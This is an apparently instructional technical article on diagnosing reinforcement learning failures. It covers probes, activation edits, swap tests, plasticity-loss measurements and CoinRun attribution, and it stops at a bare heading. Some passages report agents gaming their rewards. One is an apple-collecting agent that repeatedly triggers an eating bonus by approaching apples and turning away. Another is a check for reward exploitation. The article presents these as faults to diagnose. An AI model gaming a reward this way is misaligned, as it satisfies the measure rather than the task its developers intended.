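If a probe can't find velocity, the developer should check the labels before concluding that the network doesn't represent it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, an announcement of fixes to a widely used set of robot simulations, lists a bug that made some reported positions lag one simulation step behind. A probe trained with labels based on those positions would have learned from slightly wrong answers. It also helps to train the same architecture to predict velocity, with the correct answer supplied each time. If that succeeds, the network is large enough to represent velocity.

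A successful probe needs checking too. If the ball usually moves left in one part of the screen, a probe could predict its direction from its position alone. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) found a similar problem in language models that had to choose between asking a clarifying question and acting. Probes predicted the choice with an AUC near 1.0, where 0.5 is chance. But a simple model given only the wording and other details of the request reached 0.93 to 0.99 on one of the language models. The paper's controls included probes trained on shuffled labels, which should give chance accuracy, and probes at a position where the activations for both classes were identical, so any success would reveal a bug in the analysis.

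**The action.** A probe may be able to read a fact that has no effect on behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by deleting facts from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until no new probe beat guessing the most common label. Removing one direction w of length 1 from activations h gives h′ = h − (h·w)w. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which leaves nothing for a probe to read along w.

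Probes could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.2% compared with 94.0% before. Deleting information about detailed parts of speech reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Some of that drop came from deleting so many directions, since deleting the same number of random directions reduced accuracy to 56.5%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of deletion, although six is a small sample.

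*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the method assumes the edit removes only the chosen property. Elazar and colleagues checked this by giving the deleted property back to the model and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered for most properties but reached only 73.8% for grammatical dependencies, so that deletion had probably removed other information too. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) points out that earlier criticisms of these edits had tested whether a model could be retrained to use a deleted property. A developer debugging a policy instead needs to know whether the policy already uses the property.

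In Pong, the developer can reverse the velocity instead of deleting it. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, recommends starting with two similar inputs that lead to actions that differ in an important way. These could be two sets of frames with the ball in the same place, moving up in one and down in the other. The developer copies the activations along the velocity direction from one set to the other and checks whether the paddle reverses direction. This test gives stronger evidence than an attribution map, which can be unreliable. If the paddle's movement doesn't change, the policy may ignore velocity, or it may use a second copy of the velocity that the edit missed.

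**The reward.** Even if the paddle moves correctly, the environment may fail to reward it, or may reward something else as well. The Farama Foundation's list includes a case where the environment gave unhealthy robots a bonus meant only for "healthy" ones, those within set limits such as a range of heights. After the fix, robots learned faster.

One way to look for such faults is to compare the reward with a separate measure of success. The automatic check in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) raises a warning when the average reward, including bonuses for partial progress, is above 0.5 but the agent completes fewer than 20% of its tasks. The check gave false alarms in some environments, and the paper treats it as a rule of thumb, so a warning doesn't prove that the agent is exploiting the reward.

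### Poor reward with and without the fact

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tested most of this chain on small tasks with known answers. In each task, a hidden machine moves between a few states as it receives symbols. At each step, there is a 0.5 probability that the agent chooses the symbol; otherwise, the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols but never the state, and earns a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. In the parity task, this happens when the total number of 1s is even.

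Because the rules are known, a program can calculate the best possible success rate by working backwards. The best rate from state q with r steps left is V(q, r) = ½ max V(q′, r−1) + ½ mean V(q′, r−1), where q′ is the next state and the maximum and mean run over the possible symbols. In parity, an agent that controls the last step always succeeds, and a random last step succeeds half the time, so the best rate is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 0.67 of the best. Allchin reported every score as a fraction of the best possible, so a low score couldn't be due to the task being impossible.

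In one task, the string of symbols had to end in 1000. The agent scored only 0.41, but a probe identified the machine's state with accuracy 0.62 higher than always guessing the most common state. In another task, based on the checksum in a product barcode, the agent fell 0.82 short of the best score and the probe beat guessing by only 0.03. The same kind of network learned the checksum states perfectly when Allchin trained it on them directly, so it was large enough to learn them. Across nine tasks with clearly poor scores, the agents behaved in much the same way, but the probe's advantage over guessing ranged from 0.03 to 0.65.

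Allchin calls it a perception gap when the state is missing from the agent's activations, and a planning gap when the state can be read from them but the agent plays poorly. An agent with a planning gap may still use the state. Allchin edited the activations along the state direction in five agents, each trained with a different seed on a task where the string had to end in 101. The action changed as the machine's rules predicted in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. In two of the five agents, the edits did no better than random ones, so agents from the same program can differ in how much they use the state.

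These machines had at most 20 states, and Allchin knew the correct state at every step. Developers rarely have such complete labels, but a simulator can often supply a few useful ones, such as the velocity of a ball.

### Putting numbers on a diagnosis

Suppose a Pong agent keeps missing the ball and a probe can't decode the ball's velocity. Based on past experience, the developer starts with these invented probabilities for the cause: 60% for a code error, 25% for a setup fault, and 15% for a faulty representation that the network learned under a sound setup. The developer then estimates how likely the probe would be to fail under each cause. To apply Bayes' rule, the developer multiplies each starting probability by the corresponding estimate and rescales the results to add up to 1.

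| Cause | Before | Chance that the probe fails | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code error | 60% | 0.7 | 0.420 | 82% |
| Setup fault | 25% | 0.2 | 0.050 | 10% |
| Faulty representation, sound setup | 15% | 0.3 | 0.045 | 9% |

The products add up to 0.515, and 0.420 divided by 0.515 is about 0.82. (The final column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) So the failed probe makes a code error more likely, although a problem inside the network might seem to point to a learned fault. The result depends on the guess that 70% of code errors would prevent the network from representing velocity. If the guess were 30%, the probabilities would be 65%, 18% and 16%, close to their starting values.

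Repeating the probe on another layer would probably add little. A better second test is to process some raw observations by hand, as the design specifies, and compare them with the arrays that reach the network. A preprocessing bug would produce a mismatch, but a badly chosen design wouldn't, because the program would be following it correctly. Given that the probe has already failed, suppose the chance of a mismatch is 0.8 with a code error and 0.05 with either of the other causes, to allow for a mistake in the comparison.

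A mismatch would raise the probability of a code error from 82% to 99%. A match would lower it to 48%, with 27% for a setup fault and 25% for a faulty representation. A code error would still be the most likely cause because the bug might be elsewhere, for example in how rewards are paired with observations. The comparison takes minutes and needs no training, so it would have made sense here to run it before the probe.

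### Swapping one part at a time

The developer can compare inputs with a swap test, replacing one part of the system with a trusted version and keeping the rest fixed. Three swaps are especially useful after a failed run.

A developer can **run the saved weights in a reference environment** to help locate the fault. If the agent plays well there, the developer's own environment is probably at fault. If it plays badly in both, the fault is now in the weights, but training in a broken environment may have caused it. An agent may also play badly in a correct reference environment because the inputs are new to it. For example, an Ant agent that has only ever received zeros for contact forces may fall over when it first receives real ones.

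The developer can run logged observations through their own program and a reference implementation with the same weights, then compare the results after preprocessing, at each layer, and at the output. The first difference shows where to read the code. Logging the observations removes the environment's randomness, so one run may be enough. A difference isn't necessarily a bug, though. Hundal and colleagues found that when frames are missing from a stack, one DQN library repeats a frame and another fills the gap with zeros. A repeated frame makes a ball in the game look stationary, while a blank one makes it seem to appear from nowhere.

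Language-model developers can run the same comparison on text. When outputs change after a speed-up such as compression, *What Broke &amp; Why* recommends first measuring the KL divergence from a sampler running at ordinary 16-bit precision. Rounding alone causes some divergence, so the developer needs to know how much is normal.

**Retraining after one change** is the slowest of the three swaps, but the only one that tests whether a suspected cause affects learning. Besides the difference in episode length, Hundal and colleagues found that their three strong PPO libraries limited large gradients in different ways, and that one of them averaged gradients over several processes. They retrained all three with gradient limiting switched off, then separately retrained with the averaging switched off. The gaps in performance remained each time, although someone who had only read the code could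 easily have blamed either difference.

Other parts of the algorithm can hide the effect of a swap. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* first compared the two samplers using REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO that makes one update from each batch and has no clipping. PPO's clipping could have masked or distorted the effect of the mismatch.

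A change that improves the agent doesn't necessarily fix the original fault. Giving a Pong agent the ball's velocity as a number might help even if the old frames were correct.

### Restarting from the failed state

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to locate a fault in a system made of several learned parts. The agent collects apples in a 3D arena and must avoid hazards such as the arena's edge. One network, the dynamics model, learns to predict what the agent will see after each action. Another, the reward model, learns from human ratings to score those predicted images. To choose actions, the agent generates 128 random futures of 100 steps each, picks the one with the highest predicted return, carries out its first 50 actions, and plans again.

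Suppose the agent approaches an apple but stops before eating it. Rahtz and colleagues load that situation into the learned simulator, steer with the keyboard, and watch a graph of the predicted reward. The reward model is at fault if the images stay clear but the predicted reward doesn't rise as they approach the apple, and the dynamics model is at fault if the scene turns into a jumble of colours.

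They also look at the futures that the program generated and rejected. In one run, an apple was in view, but the agent went the other way. The program had generated a future that led to the apple, but the reward model hadn't responded to the apple in it, so the problem was in the scoring.

The team traced some failures to a rule they had written. Because the ratings depended on the distance to an apple, an agent could have received the most reward by standing next to one, so they added a bonus of 100 for eating. The program gave this bonus when the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. The agent could trigger it repeatedly by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. This was a setup fault rather than a code error, because the program calculated the bonus as intended.

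The reward model's other mistakes were harder to explain. Its scores rose and fell as apples flickered in and out of the predicted images. Rahtz and colleagues suspected that the dynamics model's poor images were the main cause, but inconsistent human ratings could also have produced some of the errors, so they made no firm recommendation. They didn't report how often each kind of failure occurred, or test the method on faults they had introduced deliberately.

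The method works well here because the dynamics model passes images to the reward model, and a person can judge an image by eye. The layers of a typical PPO agent pass activations instead, which the developer needs probes and edits to interpret.

### Where a failure lies and where it came from

The main difficulty with diagnosing a failure from the inside is that a fault found in one place may have started in another, as the apple-collecting agent also shows. The wrong scores came from the reward model, but the dynamics model or the human ratings may have caused them. Similarly, a code error that scrambles Pong's rewards could cause a fault in a learned representation, leaving the network with no readable ball velocity. Correcting the code won't change the saved weights, so the agent will still miss the ball until it trains again.

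A bad label can have the same effect, as a wrong answer label did when Anthropic trained its language model Claude Opus 4.6. In the worked example, the third category includes only faults learned under a sound setup, which avoids this overlap between the three causes, but a probe can't show whether the setup was sound.

Allchin's experiments include two failures that looked the same from the inside but responded differently to longer training. Agents trained with A2C, a simple algorithm, scored about the same as random play on both parity and a task that required tracking remainders after division by 3. Probes detected almost no trace of the state in either case. When Allchin trained for five times as long, the score on the remainder task rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe's advantage over guessing rose from 0.02 to 0.34, so the original problem was too little training. Neither number improved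 on parity. Switching from A2C to PPO helped on both tasks, though less on parity.

The rules of a task can also give evidence about a failure's origin. In parity, a 1 always flips the state and a 0 always preserves it, so no symbol brings two different histories to the same state, and the agent has to keep count from the beginning. Allchin generated 153 new machines and trained agents on them with PPO. The agents failed to represent the state in 86 of the 103 machines where no symbol merges histories in this way, and in 20 of the other 50. A developer could check for this property before training, although some machines without it were also hard.

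For code errors, the best evidence is usually in the code, as with the GRPO ratio error in *Evaluation Blindness*. Probing an affected model might have revealed odd internal behavior, but it would not have identified the faulty line.

Checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, can connect probe results to the training logs. *200 COP in MI* advises researchers to save many checkpoints and fix the random seed so that they can repeat a run exactly. If a probe can read velocity at step 100,000 but not at step 200,000, the developer can search the logs between those steps for a change in the data, rewards or settings. Repeating that stretch of training without the change would test whether it was the cause.

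## Can measurements of the network explain why learning has stalled?

A probe tests whether a network has learned one particular fact, but sometimes the network has become bad at learning anything new. Suppose the Seaquest agent improves for 50 million frames and then stops without having learned to surface for air. The developer could count the inactive units, measure how varied the activations are, and check how large the updates have become. RLExplorer's checks on weights and activations are similar. These measurements need no labels, such as the true oxygen level, and the developer can take them throughout training. However, they can look alarming even when the program is correct, and researchers disagree about how much they explain.

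### Measuring whether a network can still learn

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn from new data, and plasticity loss is the decline of that ability during training. Plasticity loss is more likely in reinforcement learning because the training targets keep changing, so the network must repeatedly overwrite what it has learned.

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, used the Atari game Up'n Down to show that a network can become slower to learn new targets as it trains. They trained an agent for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. A second network learned to predict the value function of each saved policy in turn. It took longer and longer to fit each new value function, while a network that restarted from random weights each time could fit them all.

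In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) measure plasticity by pausing training at step t, copying the weights θₜ, and training the copy for 2,000 steps to match a randomly generated function. They repeat this with ten functions and calculate P(θₜ) = b − (average final loss), where b is the loss of a simple baseline, such as always guessing the average target value. The change in plasticity since the start of training is P(θₜ) − P(θ₀), which doesn't depend on b. For example, if b is 0.5 and the average final loss is 0.1 for the starting weights but 0.4 for later ones, plasticity has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1.

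Training the network to fit random functions tests directly whether it can still learn, but it requires extra training at every checkpoint, and a network that struggles with random functions might still learn the game. Researchers therefore often track measurements that need less computation. Reward curves are a poor substitute because plasticity can decline while the return looks stable, as *AltNet* (2025) points out.

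### Rank, dormant units and gradients

**Effective rank** measures how many independent patterns the activations contain. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues record the last hidden layer's activations in a matrix, with one row per observation and one column per unit, in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Each of the matrix's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_D, measures the strength of one pattern. The effective rank is the smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_D) ≥ 0.99.

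If the singular values are 6, 3.6, 0.35 and 0.05, they add up to 10. The first two make up 96% of the total and the first three 99.5%, so the effective rank is 3. Some papers square the singular values first, which gives a rank of 2 for the same layer, so ranks from different papers may not be comparable. When the rank is very low, the network gives many different observations almost the same representation, and the output layer can't respond to them differently.

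Kumar and colleagues trained DQN agents on fixed sets of Atari data and found that a layer of 512 units ended up with an effective rank of only 20 to 100. The agents generally played worse as the rank fell. In Seaquest, when the researchers made more updates per step of play, the network became worse at fitting its targets as its rank fell, and the score levelled off.

In tests on small grid worlds, the rank fell even when the network was reset to random weights at each round of fitting. It didn't fall when the network learned from the returns that the agent actually received instead of the usual targets, which include the network's own estimate of future reward. This is good evidence that learning from its own estimates lowered the network's rank, but it doesn't show that the low rank caused the bad play.

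The **dormant-neuron score** compares a unit's activity with the rest of its layer. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the score of unit i as

sᵢ = (mean of |hᵢ|) / (average of this mean over all units in the layer),

where hᵢ is the unit's activation and the mean is over many observations. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Suppose a layer has four units with mean absolute activations of 2.0, 1.6, 0.38 and 0.02. The layer average is 1.0, so the scores are the same four numbers, and with τ at 0.025 only the last unit is dormant. With τ at 0, none is.

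Because the score is relative to the layer average, a unit can become dormant without any change in its own activation. If the first unit's activation grew to 200, the layer average would be 50.5 and the third unit's score would drop from 0.38 to less than 0.01.

Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units in DQN agents rose steadily during training. The share also rose in an image classifier when they kept shuffling the correct labels, with a jump at each shuffle, but it fell when the labels were fixed. Deleting the dormant units from a DQN agent during training didn't affect its score, so those units were contributing almost nothing. Any harm would come from having fewer units available for later learning. A network with many dormant units learned to imitate a good agent less well than a fresh network did, but the two networks also differed in other ways, since one had already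 been through a whole training run.

Sokar and colleagues also tried reviving the dormant units with a method called ReDo, which gives each one new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output hardly changes at first. On 17 Atari games, DQN's performance collapsed when they increased the number of updates per step of play, and ReDo prevented the collapse.

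The score works less well on newer architectures. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) found that the score missed units that had stopped learning in a network with layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, and shortcuts around some layers. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) proposed another definition of such units for systems with several agents, and found that repair methods worked better with it. The new definition is therefore a better guide to which units to repair, but those units could still be a side effect of whatever stalled the learning.

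The **gradient norm** measures the strength of the learning signal. The gradient g lists how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and its norm is ‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + …), so a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has a norm of 0.5. A norm near zero is a bad sign if the agent still plays badly, but normal if the network already fits its targets. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in large networks, gradient norms collapsed late in training while the share of dormant units in the value network rose. Similar networks with most of their connections removed largely avoided both problems.

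### When a PPO policy collapses

Most of this early work concerned algorithms that learn action values, such as DQN. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problems in PPO. They used six Atari games and four simulated robots, with the usual network designs and five seeds per setting. They calculated rank from squared singular values.

The policy network's rank eventually fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot experiments (four robots, each tested with two types of network unit). Performance collapsed in three of the games and for three of the robots. PPO usually passes over each batch of experience several times, and more passes made the collapse happen sooner. In Phoenix, a space shooting game, the value network's rank was still high when the policy collapsed, so bad value estimates probably weren't the cause.

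In a fully collapsed policy, every unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero. The output depends only on the final layer's constant terms, so the agent chooses actions almost at random, with the same probabilities on every screen. A developer who logs only the randomness of the actions could mistake this for healthy exploration. Checking whether the probabilities differ between screens would reveal the problem.

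PPO's clipping is meant to prevent such drastic changes, but it limits each situation separately. Moalla and colleagues use a network with only one working unit to show why this fails. Suppose the unit outputs 1 in situation x and 2 in situation y, and the policy starts with a probability of 0.5 for each of two actions. An update based on x alone raises the first action's probability in x to 0.599, which is 1.197 times its old value and just inside the usual limit of 1.2. The same weight change raises the probability in y to 0.690, or 1.38 times its old value, although the update never used y. In a network with more working units, the two situations would activate different units and interfere less.

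To test whether representations matter for the collapse, Moalla and colleagues added a penalty for changing the last hidden layer's inputs too much in one round of updates. With the penalty, Phoenix and another game, Name This Game, had no collapses. But the penalty simultaneously raised the rank, reduced the number of dead units and kept the policy closer to its clipping limits, so the experiment can't show which change helped. Moalla and colleagues say the causal link holds mainly close to the collapse, and in Atari they saw it at ranks below ten. A fall in rank from 300 to 150 would be much weaker evidence that the representation explains why learning has stalled.

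### Starting part of the network again

If the weights have become hard to train, replacing some of them should help. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposed periodically resetting part of the network to random weights and letting it learn again from stored experience. The resets were meant to counter the primacy bias, an agent's tendency to fit its early experience so heavily that later learning suffers. They improved performance across a wide range of tasks and networks. On the cheetah-run task, where the bias didn't seem to be a problem, performance dipped after each reset and recovered within a few thousand steps.

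Resets depend on the agent having enough stored experience. Many of the Atari tests lasted only 100,000 steps, so the agent could keep everything it had seen. When Nikishin and colleagues later tried resets in runs of 200 million frames, the agent kept only the last 4 million, and resets gave no significant improvement across 57 games.

The result of a reset is also hard to interpret as a diagnostic test, because the reset abruptly changes the agent's predictions. The agent then acts differently and may come across useful experience by accident. If the Seaquest agent learned to surface after a reset, the fresh weights might have helped it learn, or playing badly for a while might have taken it to the surface more often.

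### Adding fresh capacity without changing the agent's behaviour

**Plasticity injection**, which Nikishin and colleagues designed as a diagnostic tool, avoids that sudden change. They tested it on Double DQN, a more stable version of DQN, using a five-layer network. The procedure has five steps.

1. Save a copy of the agent when its progress slows or stops.
2. Split the copy's network into an encoder (the first three layers) and a head (the last two), and freeze the head's weights.
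3. Create a new head with random weights, then duplicate it. Let one of the two identical heads learn and freeze the other.
4. Calculate the network's output as the old head's output, plus that of the new trainable head, minus that of its frozen twin: h_θ(x) + h_θ′₁(x) − h_θ′₂(x).
5. Continue training both the original agent and the modified copy, and compare their scores.

If the old head outputs 5.0 for an action and each new head outputs 0.7, the total is 5.0 + 0.7 − 0.7 = 5.0. The new outputs cancel in the same way for every action in every situation, so adding the heads doesn't change the predictions. If training later raises the trainable head's output to 1.9, the total becomes 6.2. The trainable head only has to learn a correction to the old predictions, and it starts from weights that no earlier training has affected. The encoder keeps learning as before.

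The design rules out several other explanations for an improvement. The agent's predictions don't change at the moment of injection, so it doesn't suddenly start exploring differently. The number of trainable weights stays the same because the old head is frozen. Injection also replaces the optimiser's stored averages for the head, but resetting those alone had little effect when Nikishin and colleagues tested it.

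A bug in the rewards or observations would affect both agents equally. If the program never rewarded surfacing, the fresh head would learn from the same wrong rewards as the old one and probably stall at the same score. An improvement with the fresh head therefore suggests that the data contained something useful that the old head could no longer learn.

| Game | Original agent | After injection | Likely explanation |
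|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Stops improving | Final score doubles | Severe plasticity loss from about 25 million frames |
| Space Invaders | Improves more and more slowly | Improves faster late in training | Plasticity loss that matters from about 100 million frames |
| Assault | Stops at about 2,800 points | No better | Too little exploration |
| Robotank | Keeps improving | No better | No plasticity problem |

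After seeing the result for Assault, Nikishin and colleagues watched a video of a strong player and saw that at about 2,800 points, enemies begin to arrive from the left and right as well as from above. Until then, shooting sideways is useless, so the agent had learned not to do it. Fresh weights couldn't help while the agent rarely shot sideways.

They judged from the learning curves that injection gave a consistent improvement in 12 of the 57 games, a minor one in 18 (including Seaquest), a negligible effect in 24, and a negative effect in three. Each game had only three seeds. A separate comparison took each game's best result from three injection times, which favours the method because the highest of three noisy scores tends to be too high.

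Nikishin and colleagues describe plasticity loss as their best interpretation of an improvement, not a certainty. The two agents start with the same behaviour but collect different data once one begins to learn faster. The old head also still contributes to the output, so the modified network is larger. If the injection fails, the encoder may have lost plasticity, or the old head's predictions may have grown too extreme for the new head to correct.

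A positive result can also help locate the problem. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) injected fresh capacity into either the policy network or the value network of agents learning two running tasks from images, and concluded that the value network's plasticity loss was the main cause of slow learning. The test may not suit every algorithm, though. *PRIME* (2026), a paper on communication networks that use drones, cites a study by Juliani and Ash in which PPO also lost plasticity but injection didn't help. So if injection doesn't help a stalled PPO agent, the developer can't conclude that the agent's plasticity is intact.

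### Do bad readings cause the failure?

Kumar and colleagues' link between low rank and bad play did not appear consistently in a broader study. In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) trained agents on fixed datasets. With one algorithm and a few learning rates, higher rank was associated with better performance on Atari. When they included more models and a wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Some changes, such as using a different type of unit, could raise the rank without improving the agent.

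Lyle and colleagues ran a similar test on plasticity itself, using 128 DQN agents on simple tasks based on image datasets. They examined weight size, the ranks of the activations and the weights, and the share of inactive units. Each measure was positively correlated with plasticity in some tasks and negatively in others. For instance, larger weights were associated with greater plasticity loss when the images were photographs but slightly less when they were handwritten digits.

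Lyle and colleagues concluded that none of these could be the general cause. But a factor may still harm some networks even if another problem dominates in others. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that several independent mechanisms cause plasticity loss, so completely fixing one may not stop a network from losing plasticity through another. This would explain why the correlations change and why a repair can work well on one task and fail on the next.

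*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proved that a network can have a high rank and be unable to learn a task at all. In one construction, with 100 possible inputs for example, the hidden layer represents 98 of them perfectly and outputs zero for the other two. The effective rank is 98, but the network's only errors are on those two inputs, where every hidden unit is off. No gradient reaches the weights, so training changes nothing at any learning rate. A sufficiently wide network with random weights would very probably remove most of the error in one step. The example is artificial, but it shows that rank measures how varied the activations are, not whether they vary in the way the task requires.

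They also tested how well different measurements predict future learning. For pairs of saved networks, they checked how often each measurement correctly identified the network whose loss would fall by the larger proportion in one training step. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Measurement | Slowly changing regression | Digits with scrambled pixels | Clothing images, after training on digits |
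|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 98.7% | 90.6% | 97.1% |
| Squared gradient norm | – | – | 96.5% |
| Effective rank | 69.8% | 85.8% | 88.9% |
| Share of active units | 67.1% | 34.6% | 53.4% |

Wang and colleagues' own measure, optimisation readiness, is (‖g‖² / L) × (‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + V)), where g is the gradient, L is the loss and V is how much the gradient varies between batches. The first part is large when the gradient is large relative to the remaining loss, and the second is close to 1 when different batches agree on the direction. Unlike rank and unit activity, this measure uses the correct answers for the task. On the digits, the share of active units did worse than guessing, as networks with more active units tended to learn less. These tests used supervised learning, and reinforcement learning may give different results because its targets may be wrong.

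Counting active units can mislead in games too. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) studied agents whose first three layers kept their random starting weights. In Pong, only 3 to 6 of the 64 units in the next layer stayed alive, meaning they gave a nonzero output on at least one screen. When Norton subtracted the average screen from each screen, 59 to 63 units stayed alive. The agents also learned much faster. They reached a score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none had reached it in 50 million steps without the subtraction.

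Pong agents in Norton's earlier work reached expert scores of 16 to 20 with only 3 to 8 live units, after much longer training, so this evidence that dead units prevent learning is weaker than it looks. In Breakout, dividing the layer's learning rate by 49 kept more units alive and lowered the scores, though the smaller learning rate may itself have slowed learning. Most of the comparisons used one run per setting, and the results may not apply to ordinary agents, which train all their layers.

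### The same readings from bad settings and bugs

Norton's experiment also shows how input processing can kill units. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, so the inputs to the next layer are all far from zero and close together. Norton measures this with the offset, the distance from zero to the average input divided by the inputs' spread. When the offset is large, a unit with random weights usually responds to every screen or to none, and a unit that responds to none gets no gradient. The dead units would look the same whether the design left out the subtraction or a typo disabled it.

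The optimiser's settings can do similar damage. Adam, a common optimiser, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. With the usual settings, the first average adapts faster than the second. Suppose a gradient has been steady at 0.001 and jumps to 1 when the targets change. Adam's next step is about three times the normal size, and the tenth is more than six times the normal size. Lyle and colleagues produced such jumps by repeatedly reshuffling the labels of an image dataset, and most of the network's units died. Making the second average adapt faster and adding a larger constant to the denominator prevented this. A bug that suddenly changed the scale of the rewards could also make the gradients jump and kill units.

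Plasticity injection doesn't separate these causes either. In Nikishin and colleagues' experiments, its benefit grew with the learning rate and the number of updates per step of play, and shrank as the network got larger. So an improvement after injection shows that the head had become hard to train, but the original fault may be a badly chosen or mistyped learning rate.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a setting can produce the signs of plasticity loss, in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They studied PPO agents that control robots. For each joint, the network outputs an average action, and the program adds random noise with standard deviation σ. PPO usually learns σ as well, and σ tends to shrink during training.

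Grieco and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, as σ approaches zero, the gradient norm grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the sharpness of the loss at least in proportion to 1/σ². Sharpness is how quickly the gradient changes when the weights change, and high values make training unstable. To test the result, they reset σ to its starting value every 500 rounds of training on a robot arm. Over 30 seeds, the measured relationships were close to the predicted ones. Each reset changed σ suddenly while the weights hardly moved, so this is good evidence that σ itself affected the gradient norm and the sharpness.

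Grieco and colleagues then trained a four-legged robot on a floor whose slipperiness changes every 2 million steps, a standard test of plasticity loss. Ordinary PPO eventually collapses on this task, but PPO with a tuned optimiser and a penalty on large weights keeps learning. The researchers recorded how σ changed in the successful runs and forced ordinary PPO to follow the same schedule, without the penalty or the tuned optimiser. Over 100 seeds, it earned comparable rewards, and the final policies did equally well when tested without noise. The whole benefit of the penalty and tuned optimiser on this task could therefore come from keeping σ large, although they seemed to work by protecting the network's weights. Lowering the learning rate as σ shrank also prevented the collapse, but rewards stayed at about 2,000 instead of 4,000.

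This makes lost plasticity harder to distinguish from poor exploration. In the Atari experiments, a fixed schedule sets the share of random actions, so reinitializing the weights can't change it. In these PPO agents, a shrinking σ both reduces exploration and makes the network harder to train. It is therefore worth plotting σ before trying to repair the network, and resetting it in a copy of the stalled agent. When Grieco and colleagues locked one joint of the simulated arm after training, a single reset of σ let the agent adapt within 100 rounds.

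A shortage of reward can also lower the rank. Moalla and colleagues found that letting the policy and value networks share their early layers helped in Phoenix, where points are frequent. Sharing became harmful when they hid each reward with a probability of 90%. It was also harmful in Gravitar, where rewards are rare and the shared network's rank collapsed. A bug that lost nine rewards in ten would give the network the same data as hiding them deliberately, and so the same measurements. The developer could find such a bug by comparing the rewards that leave the environment with those that reach the learner.

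## Can looking inside a game-playing agent explain its mistakes?

Rank and dormant-unit counts measure how well a network can learn, but not how it responds to a particular screen. To explain why an agent ran into a hazard, a developer needs to know which objects the network detected at that moment and how they affected its decision. *Understanding RL Vision* (Jacob Hilton and colleagues, 2020) attempts this in unusual detail for an agent that plays CoinRun.

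In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin at the end, avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava. The game generates every level at random. Hilton and colleagues trained the agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps. Its network receives one 64 × 64 pixel image at a time and outputs a policy and a value estimate. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, so the value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, reduced slightly for the time it will take.

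### From activations to objects

The network has five convolutional layers, which scan the image for patterns. Each layer outputs a grid with several numbers, called channels, at each position. Hilton and colleagues focused on the third layer because its features were by far the easiest to interpret. They first calculated how much each activation in that layer contributed to the value estimate.

The simplest method is to multiply each activation by its gradient, but this fails when an effect levels off. Suppose a channel adds 0.1 to the value for each unit of activation up to 2, and nothing beyond that. If its activation is 5, the gradient is zero and the channel gets no credit, although it has raised the value by 0.2. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient while all the activations in the layer rise together from zero to their actual levels:

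attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

Here A(x) is the layer's activations for image x, F is the rest of the network up to the value estimate, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. In the example, the gradient is 0.1 for the first two fifths of the way and 0 for the rest. Its average is therefore 0.04, and 0.04 × 5 gives the correct 0.2. The attributions for an image add up to its value estimate minus F(0), the estimate the network would give if every activation in the layer were zero.

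This still leaves thousands of numbers per image. To reduce them, Hilton and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each row of a table by adding together a few shared patterns, never subtracting any. Their table had a row for every position in a few thousand images and a column for every channel. Attributions can be negative, so they put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. They then looked at the image patches where each pattern was strongest and named it, for example "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" or "enemy moving left".

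The result is a video of the agent's play with coloured patches over the objects that raise or lower the value estimate. The signs of the attributions need care. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the network could respond to the end of a level by adding 1% for each, or by adding 3% for the coin and subtracting 1% for the wall. The estimate would be the same, but in the second case the wall would look like bad news. (The link between the coin and the end of the level mattered again when other researchers moved the coin and agents ran past it.)

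### Why the agent failed 1 level in 200

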